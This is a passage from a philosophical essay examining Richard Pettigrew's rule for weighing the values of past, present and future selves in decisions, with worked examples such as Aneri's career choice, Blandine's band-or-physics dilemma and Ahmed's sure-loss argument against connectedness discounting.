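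Pettigrew's rule leaves out the officer's score of 2 for conservation work, because no officer exists in the outcome where Aneri works in conservation. On the proposal that higher-order preferences should settle the matter, that low score brought conservation down to 4.8. Bykvist likewise ignores what a person would think of a life while living a different one. If the officer gets all the weight, the comparison is 7 with 6, as on the diagonal view. If the present self gets all the weight, it is 3 with 6, as on the most conservative answer. Pettigrew thinks both extremes are wrong for someone in Aneri's position. Giving the officer all the weight would ignore the value she now places on self-direction, and giving her present self all the weight would never let her escape her current values unless doing so served them.

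Pettigrew intends each self to use the rule when it decides. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) describes someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media but knows that, once online, they will want to stay for half an hour, and that afterwards they will wish they had logged off. Suppose the selves before and after value five minutes at 10 and half an hour at 2, while the tempted self values them at 6 and 10. With equal weights, five minutes scores about 8.7 and half an hour about 4.7, so even the tempted self should log off after five minutes. It would have reason to stay online only if it gave itself more than two thirds of the weight.

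### Why combine utilities

Pettigrew could have combined the selves' preference rankings instead of their utilities. The best-known obstacle to doing this is the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can always satisfy three conditions. The first is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group must prefer it too. The second is that no individual may dictate the group's ranking. The third is that the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how the individuals rank those two.

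Pettigrew finds Arrow's third condition implausible for selves. He imagines two people who know that their values will change. Each could become a librarian, a park ranger, a carpenter, an actor or a police officer. Each self of the first person ranks librarian and police officer in the same order as the corresponding self of the second, but some of the second person's later selves put other careers between the two, or above both. If we give each career 5 points for a first place, 4 for a second and so on, and average over the possible selves, the first person should become a librarian (4.5 points to 4.25) and the second a police officer (3.5 to 2.25). This method, the Borda count, sensibly breaks the third condition, because the number of options a self ranks between two careers roughly indicates how strongly it prefers one to the other.

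The Borda count gives voters an incentive to misreport their rankings. Selves can't do this, because the method uses their real rankings. But Pettigrew points out that a self set on joining the police might try to make itself hate libraries, so that being a librarian would fall to the bottom of its list and lose points.

Pettigrew rejects rankings mainly because they leave out how strongly a self prefers one option to another. Suppose three selves give one option 10, 4 and 7, and another option 1, 5 and 3. The first option has the higher average, 7 to 3. If they instead give the first option 5, 1 and 6, and the second 4, 10 and 4, each self ranks the options as before, but the second option now has the higher average, 6 to 4. Aneri's two selves disagree about which job is better, so their rankings alone give each job one vote. The threshold of 1/4 depends on the sizes of the numbers, which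 the rankings omit.

Combining the selves' expected utilities would preserve strength of preference, but an expected utility mixes what a self values with what it believes. Suppose the officer's enthusiasm for police work would rest partly on an exaggerated belief about how much crime patrols prevent. Aneri has no reason to adopt that belief now, even if she wants to give weight to the officer's values. She can include those values without the belief by applying her own credences to the officer's utilities for each detailed outcome.

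Pettigrew argues that people can agree on a conclusion for reasons that don't fit together, and that we should then combine their reasons before drawing a conclusion. He imagines two historians in separate archives studying a controversial theory that two documents would together prove. Each has found one document and doubts that the other has found theirs, so each thinks the theory improbable. The average of their probabilities would also be low, although together they have the proof. Pettigrew uses examples like this to argue that a group may sometimes reject an option that every member prefers.

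### Why only present credences count

The rule combines utilities from several times but uses only present credences. Burri explains that Pettigrew considers past and future credences relevant, but thinks a rational person's present credences already take them into account. A weighted average of credences would therefore add nothing. For example, if Aneri remembers that she was once sure she would hate shift work, she can treat that as evidence, and if she knows what she will believe after training, she can ask whether those beliefs will be well founded.

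The same procedure doesn't work for utilities, at least if values don't aim at truth. Aneri can learn exactly how much the officer would value conformity without gaining any reason to value it more herself. The officer could then complain that Aneri had treated the officer's values only as information and given them no weight in the decision. Pettigrew thinks a group's members can make the same complaint when someone chooses for them using the chooser's own values.

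### The argument for averages

Pettigrew defends weighted averages over other ways of combining utilities, such as the median or geometric mean, with what he calls the *principle of minimal mutilation*. When selves disagree, the combined utilities have to differ from those of at least some selves, but they should not differ more than necessary. We should reject a proposed combination if some alternative would be closer to every self's utilities.

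Suppose we want one pair of utilities to represent both the applicant, who gives conservation 6 and police work 3, and the officer, who gives them 2 and 7. If we plot conservation on one axis and police work on the other, each self is a point, and the weighted averages are the points on the straight line between them. The principle rules out (6, 7), which takes the higher score for each job, because the midpoint of the line, (4, 5), is closer to both selves. The midpoint is about 2.8 units from each self, while (6, 7) is 4 units from each.

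A theorem that Pettigrew traces to the statistician Bruno de Finetti shows that for any proposal that is not a weighted average, some alternative is closer to every self. It also shows that any alternative to a weighted average is further from at least one self.

The theorem in this form requires us to measure distance in the ordinary geometrical way, by squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. Pettigrew derives the measure from five conditions:

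- Distance depends only on which pairs of scores two selves give, whatever options the scores are for.
- Adding an option on which two selves agree exactly doesn't change the distance between them.
- When there is only one option, distance increases with the difference between the two scores.
- If two selves are equally far from a third on some options, and one of them is closer on the remaining options, then that one is closer overall.
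- Swapping a self's scores for two options, so that it no longer ranks them as another self does, increases the distance between the two selves, and comparable swaps increase it equally.

The last and least obvious condition concerns swapping two of a person's scores. In Pettigrew's example, Ben gives archery, badminton, curling and darts 8, 4, 6 and 2, and Anya gives them 10, 7, 4 and 1. Anya could swap her scores for archery and badminton, or her scores for curling and darts. In each pair, her scores are 3 apart and Ben's are 4 apart, and the swap would make her rank the two options in the opposite order to him. Pettigrew says that both swaps must take her equally far from Ben.

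The condition matters because it excludes an obvious rival measure, which adds up the differences without squaring them. On that measure, Anya starts 8 units from Ben, and the swaps take her to 10 and 12. If we used it for Aneri, (6, 7) would be 4 units from the applicant and 4 from the officer. The midpoint's distances from the two would also total 8, and no alternative would be closer to both than (6, 7). I doubt that many people have firm enough intuitions about swapped scores to choose between the two measures. But Pettigrew notes that later work has extended the theorem to a much broader range of measures, so his case does not depend on the exact geometrical one.

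The argument depends most on the principle of minimal mutilation. Suppose both of Aneri's selves give time with friends a utility of 2, and both undervalue it. Every weighted average is then also 2, and the principle rules out any other number. That is reasonable if the selves' own values are all we have to go on, but an objectivist would see no merit in staying close to two mistaken opinions. The argument therefore shows how to combine the values of different selves if we have already decided to combine them, but it gives little reason to do so rather than look for a better standard.

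The argument applies equally to utilities and credences, so Pettigrew also has to answer an objection to averaging credences, even though his rule never averages them. Suppose one person is sure that a coin has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, and another is sure that the chance is 90 per cent. Both think that the first toss has no bearing on the second. If we average their credences equally, the credence in heads on the second toss is 0.5, but it rises to 0.82 if we suppose that the first toss lands heads. The average seems to have lost the independence on which they agreed. Pettigrew replies that a person with these averaged credences can still know that the tosses don't influence each other. For this person, the first toss is evidence about which way the coin is biased.

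### A changing group of selves

The theorem applies to a fixed group whose members all have opinions about the same options. Aneri's group depends on what she chooses, because the officer belongs to it only if she joins the police. For each outcome, the rule uses only the utilities that the selves in that outcome give to it, and the weights can vary between outcomes. So an outcome's decision utility can be anything from the lowest of these utilities to the highest. Conservation must get 6, but police work can get anything from 3 to 7. The rule even permits the pair (6, 7), which the theorem excludes for a fixed group, because the officer can have all the weight in the outcome where she exists. The mathematics gives Aneri very little guidance until she has settled the weights.

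Averages also lose an attractive feature when the group changes. In a fixed group with fixed weights, if every member gives one outcome a higher utility than another, that outcome also has the higher average. Suppose instead that police work would make Aneri more enthusiastic about everything. She now gives conservation 6 and police work 5, but as a police officer she would give them 12 and 10. She prefers conservation now and would still prefer it in either job. Yet on Pettigrew's rule, conservation is worth 6 and police work is worth 10 − 5α, where α is the weight of her present self, so she should join the police unless α is at least four fifths.

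Pettigrew sometimes overrides unanimous preferences because people may agree on a conclusion because they have different beliefs, as the historians do. But Aneri's selves can agree on every fact. He could instead say, as Bykvist does when he gives up Dominance, that the life she would value more is the better choice even if she would always rank it second. His rule would then have the same problem as the diagonal view, that an option can win because it makes a person easier to please. Giving the present self some weight limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

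### How finely to describe the outcomes

The philosopher Matthias Hild identified another problem for methods that combine utilities before calculating expected utilities. Their recommendations can depend on how much detail we include in the outcomes. In Pettigrew's version, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home. They both rate staying at home 0. They know the film is either a biopic of the president or a political drama set in the city, and each thinks it is probably the kind they like.

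| | Utility of the biopic | Utility of the drama | Credence that it is the biopic | Expected utility of going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maura | 3 | −5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Noni | −5 | 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Average utility | −1 | −1 | | |

If we describe the outcome only as seeing *Washington*, each of them gives it a utility of 1, so the average is 1 and they should go. If we distinguish the two kinds of film, the average utility is −1 for either kind, so they should stay at home. Pettigrew calls such preferences unstable, and they would make the rule useless if we had no reason to choose one description over another.

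He argues in his draft that the same thing can happen within one person's life. He imagines deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie, who might turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. Over ten years he would gather evidence about which she is, and his values would change as he did. At every stage, being her parent has an expected utility of 2 for him, compared with 1 for not adopting. On a simple description, adopting wins by 2 to 1. But when he distinguishes the possibilities by Sophie's temperament and the evidence he would receive, and gives equal weight to his selves at three different times, adopting scores 0.

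The draft gets 0 by treating an introverted and an extroverted Sophie as equally likely whatever evidence he has received. This is questionable, because in two of the four ways his evidence could develop, he ends up certain of her temperament. If we instead give the possibilities probabilities that fit his later credences, the detailed calculation also comes to 2, and the instability disappears. More generally, when the weights are fixed, both descriptions give the same answer as long as later selves change their beliefs only by learning and their new values contain no further clues about the facts.

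Instability is still possible when those conditions fail. If Noni were Maura's future self, and Maura's beliefs about the film were going to drift without new evidence, Maura would face the same conflict between 1 and −1. Instability could also return if the weights depended on what the person later discovered.

Pettigrew responds by insisting on one level of description. He thinks we should add detail to the outcomes until no further detail would change the utility that any past, present or possible future self gives them. If a person only ever cared about pleasure and pain, the description would need to include all their pleasures and pains, but not the number of stars in the universe. For Maura and Noni, the right description distinguishes the biopic from the drama, so they should stay at home. This fits his view that we should combine reasons before conclusions, because each of them expects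 to enjoy the film only because of a belief that the other rejects.

The response gives a principled way to choose a description, but it is hard to apply. Aneri would have to include in the description everything she might come to care about as an officer, such as the traditions of a particular station, which she may never have heard of. She probably needs less detail if she expects her beliefs to change only as she learns. An incomplete description is more likely to mislead her if she expects to absorb her colleagues' beliefs along with their values.

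### Trustee or delegate

One can also object to the role the rule gives the present self. Political theorists distinguish delegates, who carry out the wishes of the people they represent, from trustees, who use their own judgement about what would be best for those people. Perhaps the present self should be a trustee. It would then take past and future selves into account as part of what it values, but they could not outvote it.

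If Aneri gives her present self a weight of 0.2, police work has a value of 6.2 and conservation 6, so under the rule she should join the police. But when she gave police work a 3, she had already taken into account the contentment she expects to find in it, and she still prefers conservation by a wide margin. A trustee would act on that judgement, whereas the rule requires her to act against it because of the opinion of an officer who will exist only if she joins. The rule may also count the officer's contentment twice, once in Aneri's 3 and again in the officer's 7.

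One reply is that Aneri should leave her concern for the officer out of her local utilities and let the weights represent it. This would avoid the double counting, but she would have to separate what she wants for herself now from what she wants for her own future, and few people's attitudes to their careers divide so neatly. If Aneri wants work she can be proud of for thirty years, that single concern belongs to her present self and is about her later ones.

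A better reply is that trustees can neglect the people in their care. If a present self considers its later selves only insofar as it values them, and it cares nothing about them, it will ignore them. Pettigrew thinks the present self has something like a moral duty to its later selves, and a duty does not end when the person who has it stops caring. He compares this to making political choices against one's own narrow interests because other people's interests matter too. But a trustee can accept such a duty. A citizen who votes for higher taxes to help others usually does so because she thinks it is fair, so she is acting on her own values.

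The objection seems to me strong in Aneri's case and much weaker in Fernando's. Fernando's retired self will exist whatever he decides and will have to live on the pension he commits to now, so it has a good claim to a say. The police officer Aneri might become has no such claim before she joins the police, and if she takes the conservation job, that officer will never exist to complain. Pettigrew can allow for this difference, because his weights may vary between people and between outcomes. He would then need to explain why selves that a person can avoid becoming should get less weight than selves that the person will become anyway.

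Higher-order preferences might supply part of the explanation, because they could help to set the weights. Pettigrew rejects them as a complete solution in a short chapter. David Strohmaier's (2021) review in *The Philosophical Quarterly* suggests that they deserve more than three pages, especially as they return later in the book. If Aneri would much rather remain someone who cares about self-direction, she might give her present self 0.7 and the officer 0.3, and police work would then be worth 4.2 against 6 for conservation. The officer would probably be just as glad to be someone who values conformity, and would reverse those weights. By using her own weights, Aneri would be relying on her present preferences to decide how much those preferences should count.

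## Whether abandoned values still count

From the age of 7 until he was 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet. He knew other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else. He then lost the desire without coming to think poetry mattered any less. In *Reasons and Persons* he asks whether his past desire still gives him a reason to try to write poems. Pettigrew pairs this with the moral philosopher Richard Hare's case of someone who wanted as a small boy to drive trains. At 18 he has graduated in classics and is about to start a doctorate in Greek literature when someone unexpectedly offers him a job as an engine driver. He has to decide whether his boyhood ambition should count for anything.

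Pettigrew's rule can give weight to past selves as well as later ones, though most people would probably say that abandoned values shouldn't count. Aneri's selves include the police officer only if she joins the police, while the graduate's selves include the small boy whatever the graduate chooses. On the other hand, the boy will not have to live with the result of that choice.

The two cases are awkward for anyone who thinks that a life goes well when the person's desires are fulfilled, and that it makes no difference when the person has those desires. Parfit uses his own case against self-interest theorists who hold this view. If they count past desires equally, they have to say that he has a strong reason to write poems, which is hard to believe. If they ignore past desires because they are past, they admit that timing can matter, and they need another argument for giving future desires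 the same weight as present ones.

Parfit also imagines that he has worked for fifty years to save Venice and has paid regularly into a fund for the city. Throughout, his two strongest desires are that Venice survive and that he be one of its saviours. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about Venice. He has only a few years left to live, so his present and future desires may add up to less than the two he has lost. If past desires count as much as present and future ones, it would be irrational for him to stop paying.

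This result depends on giving a desire more weight the longer it lasts. Parfit finds that plausible for a person's strongest desires but is unsure about weak ones. *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* points out that anyone who wants to maximize the satisfaction of all their desires has to compare preferences held at different times and for different lengths of time.

### Desires that lapse and desires that don't

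The usual argument against counting abandoned desires is that many desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if they still feel like swimming then. If they no longer do, staying on the beach frustrates no desire. Parfit thinks this is true of many desires, especially those we have because we expect their fulfilment to satisfy us.

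This solution fails for desires that aren't conditional on the person continuing to have them. Parfit's own ambition was one, and so are many desires about other people. He imagines talking to a stranger on a train and strongly wanting her to succeed in life, although he knows that they will never meet again and that his concern will soon fade. People who expect death to be the end of them also have wishes about what happens afterwards, and these can't be conditional on their still having them then.

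Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, doubts that conditional desires, in which a person wants something only if they will go on wanting it, are common. Such a desire is a complicated attitude, and a change in people's preferences doesn't show that they had it. They may have kept the old desire and acquired a stronger one.

People also lose desires because they reject the ideals behind them, and Parfit agrees that it is usually rational to ignore such desires. But he never came to think less of poetry, so that reason doesn't apply to his case either.

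Rønnow-Rasmussen considers the remaining options for preference utilitarians, who hold that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. They could give past preferences no value because it is too late to satisfy them. But satisfying a preference only requires the preferred event to happen, and Parfit could still write poems. They could instead value only the pleasure of satisfaction, which an abandoned preference no longer brings. But then a parent's wish for their daughters to be happy, whether or not the parent ever finds out, would count for nothing in itself.

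Another option is to always count past preferences at full strength. In Rønnow-Rasmussen's example, Tom is deciding whether to sell the house he inherited from his parents, and doesn't mind either way. His sister once strongly opposed selling it, but she has recently changed her mind and would now mildly prefer a sale. If strength is all that matters, Tom should keep the house for the sake of a preference his sister no longer holds, and she will be disappointed.

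One compromise would be to count past preferences for less, or only when they don't conflict with present ones. Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that this needs a justification. He argues that if satisfying a preference is valuable in itself, and what is valuable in itself has the same value in every situation, then a conflict with another preference can't remove that value. This objection relies on a strict conception of intrinsic value that he takes from G. E. Moore. Someone who rejects that conception can accept the compromise, but they still have to explain why past preferences should count for less.

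### Bykvist and McKerlie

In 2003, Bykvist argued that preference utilitarians can avoid the problem without excluding past preferences just because they are past. He thought the problem affects many other people too, since anyone who believes that happiness partly consists in success in one's lifetime ambitions has to decide what to say when a person forms new ones.

The later version of his diagonal view excludes old ambitions without favouring any particular time in a person's life. The young Parfit's wish to be a poet in middle age doesn't affect how well off he is in middle age, because by then he no longer holds it. Any opinions he forms about middle age when he is old don't affect it either.

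But Bykvist also came to think that people's attitudes towards other periods of their life can affect how good that life is as a whole, as when an unhappy child longs for a fulfilling future and later gets it. Parfit's life as a whole might then be slightly worse because he never became a poet. If prudence requires people to maximize their own welfare, as Bykvist assumes elsewhere, Parfit would have some reason to write poems after all. The strength of that reason depends on how much such attitudes count, which Bykvist leaves open.

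McKerlie (2007), in *Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time, and Well-Being*, criticizes the search for a rational attitude towards time. Some philosophers would take both present and later values into account, some would follow present values, and others would judge each period by the values the person will have in it. He argues that all three views face serious objections, and suggests starting with well-being instead. People have more well-being when they approve of the way their life is going or respond to it positively in some other way.

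This accounts for Hare's graduate without any rule about when a preference was held. If he would drive trains without enthusiasm, the job would lack something that makes a life good, and the enthusiasm he felt as a boy can't supply it. But McKerlie's condition doesn't show that abandoned ambitions count for nothing. The condition is that a positive response adds to well-being, and other things could add to it as well, such as success in a project the person has stopped caring about.

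Bykvist replied in *Comments on Dennis McKerlie's ‘Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time’* (2007). He agreed with most of the article, including its criticism of the present-aim theory, and conceded some of the difficulties it raised for his own theory. He also asked whether McKerlie's proposal did much better. The two proposals differ little over the engine driver, because both take into account how he would feel about the job while doing it. Neither gives special importance to what a past self did for the present self, which is the basis of Pettigrew's case for past values.

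### From Roshni to Blandine

Pettigrew argues against the claim that past values should never have any weight. He attributes it to the philosopher Richard Brandt, who thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Because the claim allows no exceptions, Pettigrew needs only one case in which a person may reasonably give some weight to past values.

The first case Pettigrew considers, which Brandt credits to Parfit and James Griffin, does not help. Bill has been an atheist all his life and has always valued facing death without the comfort of religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If past values never count, it seems he should send for one, which many people find hard to accept. Brandt replied that we can ignore Bill's new desire because it isn't "ideal". Pettigrew points out that Bill would then have no values left to guide him,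 since Brandt has already ruled out the old ones.

Pettigrew thinks Bill still has his atheist values and is merely tempted to act against them, so we don't need to appeal to his past values. He compares Bill with Brenda, an atheist who is moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* and converts. On her way home she has a car accident, and as she is dying, she asks for a priest. Her values really have changed, and few people would say she should defer to her old ones.

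Pettigrew's own argument begins with a case involving two people, Roshni and her grandmother, who has died. Her grandmother worked long hours in manual jobs to put Roshni's mother through school, and later gave up painting and country walks to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. Roshni leans slightly towards not going to university, but she decides to go because she knows her grandmother wanted her to. Pettigrew says that nobody would think Roshni was wrong to count a dead woman's wishes. He adds that we can benefit the dead by bringing about something they valued consistently throughout their lives, provided that it was permissible for them to value it.

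Blandine is in a similar position towards her past selves. For years, she wanted to be in a band and convey emotions she couldn't put into words. She gave up time with her school friends to practise her instruments and to study, since she didn't expect to earn much from music. Two weeks ago, her values changed, and she now cares most about particle physics. On the same day, some friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics. She has the university offer only because her past selves worked for it. Pettigrew concludes that she may give their values some weight, as Roshni does her grandmother's.

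One obvious difference is that Roshni's grandmother never gave up her hopes for Roshni, whereas Blandine has given up on music. Pettigrew replies that none of Blandine's past selves gave up on it. Each still valued music when it ceased to exist, just as the grandmother still valued education when she died.

Much of this reply's force comes from describing a person as several selves. A self, by definition, keeps the same values for as long as it lasts, so it can never abandon them. But a person can abandon values, as Blandine did, so music does not count as something she has valued consistently throughout her life. Pettigrew argues for thinking of her as several selves partly because people say things like "I was a different person then". But people also say that they have changed their minds, and Blandine might well describe her change that way.

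### What one self can owe another

Pettigrew goes further and argues that past values sometimes *must* have weight. According to his *Beneficiary Principle*, a self that has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by its past selves is obliged to give their preferences some weight. He bases this on a matching principle for separate people, which resembles ideas that H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls used to explain why people who benefit from public services should help pay for them. Unlike Hart and Rawls, who require beneficiaries to make the same kind of sacrifice as everyone else, Pettigrew requires them only to take the benefactors' preferences into account, since benefactors don't always want others to make the same sacrifice.

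The obligation arises only if the benefit is just. Pettigrew imagines parents who take second jobs and remortgage their house to send their daughter to an expensive school, in a society where the right accent and contacts bring an unfair advantage. He thinks she has no obligation to take their preferences into account. When the benefit is just, the obligation is stronger if the person sought the benefit than if they couldn't refuse it. Larger sacrifices strengthen the obligation and increase the minimum weight the person must give to the benefactor's preferences. He is less sure whether the size of the benefit matters. If two strangers spend an afternoon searching for your lost son, you seem to owe as much to the one who doesn't find him as to the one who does, but it seems wrong that a tiny benefit could create a large obligation.

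Libertarians object that nobody can create obligations for other people by doing them favours they never requested. Robert Nozick's example is someone who throws books into people's houses and then demands payment. Pettigrew replies that Nozick himself thinks people can claim unowned land and thereby oblige others, without their consent, to keep off it, so he can't object to every obligation imposed without consent. Pettigrew adds that a debt of gratitude may exist even if nobody may enforce it.

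To show that we can be obliged to consider preferences we don't share, Pettigrew imagines a group whose members take turns being the only one who can make decisions. Whoever is deciding should consider what the others want. As he says, this obligation comes from having power that the others lack, not from benefits. The example supports a duty to other selves in general, but it seems to fit later selves better than past ones, because Blandine's past selves have already had their turn to decide and won't have to live with her decision.

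Another worry is that people could use the principle for moral blackmail. Someone might do favours for a friend to make the friend feel obliged to start a relationship. Pettigrew answers that such favours are investments rather than sacrifices. An action is a sacrifice only if the person doesn't expect compensation and wouldn't receive any even if the intentions behind the action were fulfilled.

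This definition makes it harder to apply the principle to Blandine. Suppose her past selves stayed at home and practised so that she would become a musician. If she became one, their intentions would be fulfilled and they would be compensated, so on this definition they made no sacrifice and she owes them nothing. Pettigrew therefore suggests that they worked to put her in a strong position to choose. But then they were trying to give her a free choice, and she respects their efforts by choosing physics if she wants to. He can say that they also hoped she would choose music, and that this hope deserves some weight. The same problem arises for Roshni, because on his definition her grandmother made a sacrifice only if she wanted Roshni to have the option of going to university.

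Even if the principle applies, it may not change Blandine's decision. Suppose she and her later selves rate physics 8 and the band 3, while her past selves rate physics 4 and the band 9. If her past selves together have a weight of 0.2, physics scores (0.8 × 8) + (0.2 × 4) = 7.2 and the band scores (0.8 × 3) + (0.2 × 9) = 4.2. She should join the band only if her past selves have more than half of the weight. By contrast, Roshni's preference was so slight that her grandmother's wishes could easily reverse it.

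### What Roshni ought to care about

One can object that Roshni's case shows only what she ought to care about, not whose utilities should enter her choice. Perhaps she ought to be grateful to her grandmother, who did so much for her. If she is, going to university will have a higher utility for her, and she can decide using her own utilities without adding her grandmother's.

Pettigrew's own explanation of the case seems to support this objection. He says that Roshni's concern may come from a desire to do good for someone who made sacrifices for her and a belief that we can benefit the dead. Roshni has both of these attitudes now. If her utility for university already reflects them, adding her grandmother's utility would count the same consideration twice.

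Pettigrew could reply that Roshni would have the obligation even if she felt no gratitude. But this is compatible with the objection, since what a person ought to care about doesn't depend on what they do care about. Leaving out her grandmother's utilities also fits better with how gratitude usually works. We can repay a benefactor in many ways, and we don't normally count their preferences when we choose a career. Blandine could be grateful for her years of practice and play music with her friends at weekends, but still choose her degree entirely on her present values.

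### Debts to the past

Dale Dorsey defends a stronger claim for the past in *Prudence and past selves* (2017). He argues that we can benefit our past selves, and that traditional theories of prudence can't easily accommodate this. He thinks it is defensible to favour the present and future for some of the goods that make up a person's welfare. But when it comes to the success or failure of long-term projects, he thinks prudence is neutral between past, present and future.

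This helps to explain why the cases feel different. Hare's boy had an ambition but, as far as we know, did nothing about it. The man who wanted to save Venice worked at it for fifty years, and if his help could still decide whether the effort succeeds, it seems less absurd to say that he has a reason to continue. Blandine is somewhere in between. But joining the band might not complete her old project, because she wanted to share emotions through music and no longer cares about doing that. If a project depends on the values behind it, a person who has lost those values may be unable to make it succeed.

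Other philosophers argue that we have moral duties to our past selves. Grandjean and Baehni, in *Moral Duties to Past-Selves*, start from the common beliefs that we have duties to ourselves and to people who are no longer present. They use imaginary cases of time travel and argue that leaving past selves out of morality is arbitrary. Munch (2023), in *What We Owe Past Selves*, argues that if we should respect the privacy of the dead, we should sometimes respect the privacy of our past selves too. That might give someone a reason not to publish a diary they once meant to keep secret.

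These arguments depend on the comparison with other people, especially the dead. Leuenberger (2025), in *Duties to the unified self*, explains why philosophers who believe in duties to oneself often divide the self in this way. If I owed a duty to myself, it seems I could release myself from it whenever I liked, and then it would hardly be a duty, but a past self can't release anyone from a duty. Leuenberger objects that a person has interests beyond those of any single part. For example, Blandine may have an interest in being free to change direction that doesn't belong specifically to the musician or the physicist.

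Dorsey argues that past values have a real claim, because a person could have a reason to complete a long project even if they no longer cared about it. The claim covers only projects that can still succeed, so it doesn't help Hare's boy and may not help Blandine. Grandjean and Baehni and Munch also argue for real claims, but a duty to respect a past self's privacy is very different from a duty to let that self influence one's choice of career. The argument from Roshni to Blandine seems to support only present respect. It shows that Blandine may, and perhaps should, care about what her past selves did for her, which she can do without giving their utilities any separate weight.

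## How much weight a later self should get

Under Pettigrew's weighted sum, Aneri should join the police only if the officer she would become gets more than three quarters of the weight. The rule doesn't specify the weights, so Pettigrew bases them on Parfit's idea that a person may reasonably care less about a later self who is less closely linked to them.

### Psychological connectedness

Parfit calls the link *psychological connectedness*. It consists of direct connections between a person's mental states at two times, such as a memory of an earlier experience, or a belief, trait or desire that the person still has. Connectedness comes in degrees. Tomorrow Aneri will remember most of today and keep nearly all her opinions, but in thirty years she will have lost many of both. *Psychological continuity* requires only an overlapping chain of strong connections from one day to the next, so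 Aneri at 80 will be fully continuous with Aneri now even if few direct connections survive. Parfit thinks both relations give people reason for special concern about their own future. Because connectedness weakens over time, he concludes it can be rational to care less about one's distant future.

Parfit does not think that time matters in itself. *Rationality and Time* (Parfit 1984) describes a claim that most people accept, that we should not care less about our more distant future simply because it is further away. For example, we should not postpone a pain if we know that this will make it much worse. We can accept this claim and still give a later self less weight because it is less connected to our present self.

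It also differs from discounting for uncertainty. Pettigrew imagines preferring one block of chocolate today to two in a week, although he would enjoy each block equally. The risk of dying first would explain this only if he thought he had a 50 per cent chance of dying within the week.

*Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice* (Bartels and Rips) explored connectedness as one reason people value $100 tomorrow more than $100 in ten years. But explaining why people discount the future does not show that they are right to. Parfit (1982) argues that the connections must have some rational significance, because without memory and intention we could not act, plan or even think. That is true, but it doesn't follow that concern should shrink whenever connections are lost.

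Pettigrew compares a close future self to a close friend, whose pleasures we care about more than a stranger's. The comparison is limited because strangers can usually look after themselves, whereas a distant self depends entirely on earlier selves if nobody else will provide for the person's old age.

### The Russian nobleman

Shared values are one kind of connection, and Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman shows what may happen when they are lost. In Pettigrew's retelling, Pyotr is a nineteenth-century count and a socialist who will inherit vast estates when his father dies. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants who farm it, and arranges that only his wife, Anna, can cancel it. Because he has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, he asks her to promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. Years later, when Pyotr has become bourgeois and his father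 dies, he asks Anna to cancel the document.

Parfit thinks Anna should refuse. This is puzzling because people can usually release others from promises made to them. He argues that the older man is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the young socialist, so he can't release Anna from her promise, just as a child can't release their father from a promise he made to their mother.

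A simpler explanation is that Anna promised to refuse this very request, so the promise would have been pointless if the request could cancel it. Our sympathy for the peasants may also influence our judgement. Suppose a young landowner made his wife promise to keep the land from the peasants whatever he said later, and then became a socialist. Many people would be less sure that she should follow his earlier wishes, although his two selves would be no more closely connected than Pyotr's.

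### Weights that fall as values diverge

Pettigrew proposes that, other things being equal, a self should get more weight the closer its utilities are to those of the present self. Only utilities for outcomes that the person thinks are possible, given the options, should count, so it doesn't matter how a later self would feel about, for example, George Eliot becoming prime minister in the 2020s.

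He is partly responding to a problem with equal weights, which can favor adapting to bad circumstances. Suppose someone in an oppressive society has one past, one present and one future self. They can campaign for reform or learn to value the society as it is. If they campaign, all three selves will rate the result 4. If they adapt, the past and present selves will rate the result 2, but the future self will rate it 9. With equal weights, adapting scores (2 + 2 + 9)/3, or about 4.3, and campaigning scores 4.

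Pettigrew finds this result intolerable. We could avoid it by giving no weight to a self with impermissible values, but this would not help with milder cases, where a person's new values are harmless and yet we may feel that the person has "sold out" by giving up the old ones so easily. Pettigrew thinks our disapproval grows with the distance between the old values and the new, so he gives a later self less weight the further its values are from the old ones.

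Aneri's present values differ greatly from the officer's, so suppose she gives her present self a weight of 0.8 and the officer 0.2. Police work then scores (0.8 × 3) + (0.2 × 7) = 3.8, against 6 for conservation. Even if the officer got 0.7, police work would score only 5.8. Pettigrew's proposal implies that a self with closer values gets more weight than one with more distant values, but it includes no formula for the weights, so the 0.2 is an assumption made for this example.

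### Trades that lead to a sure loss

Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, objects that discounting for connectedness can lead people into a series of trades that leaves them worse off. This happens because some connections last longer than others. Most of a person's trivial memories of today will fade within days, while their character traits may last for years. A day's delay therefore reduces connectedness more if it comes soon than if it comes much later, when only the lasting connections remain.

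In Ahmed's deliberately unrealistic example, a person loses half of their memory connections and a fifth of their character traits each day, and both kinds of connection count equally. A unit of well-being in two days is then worth about 0.68 of a unit tomorrow, but a unit in three days is worth about 0.72 of a unit in two days. A person who discounts this way every day will become more impatient about a particular delay as it approaches.

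Ahmed uses more extreme numbers to show how this leads to a loss. On Monday, a woman expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. She regards a Thursday unit as worth 0.8 of a Wednesday unit, so she gives up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday, which are worth 24 Wednesday units to her. By Tuesday, Wednesday is closer, and she regards a Thursday unit as worth only 0.2 of a Wednesday unit. She now gives up 40 units on Thursday, worth 8 Wednesday units to her, for 10 more on Wednesday.

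| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Before any trade | 60 | 60 |
| After Monday's trade | 40 | 90 |
| After Tuesday's trade | 50 | 50 |

She has lost 10 units on each day and gained nothing. Foreseeing the second offer would not prevent this. If she refused the first trade, she would still accept the second and end up with 70 units on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday. On Monday, she values that at 70 + (0.8 × 20) = 86, which is less than the 90 she gives to having 50 units on each day, so she would still accept Monday's trade. She is open to this loss because her discount rate changes. Someone who always discounted each day's delay by the same factor would also care less about the distant future, but could not be led into a loss this way.

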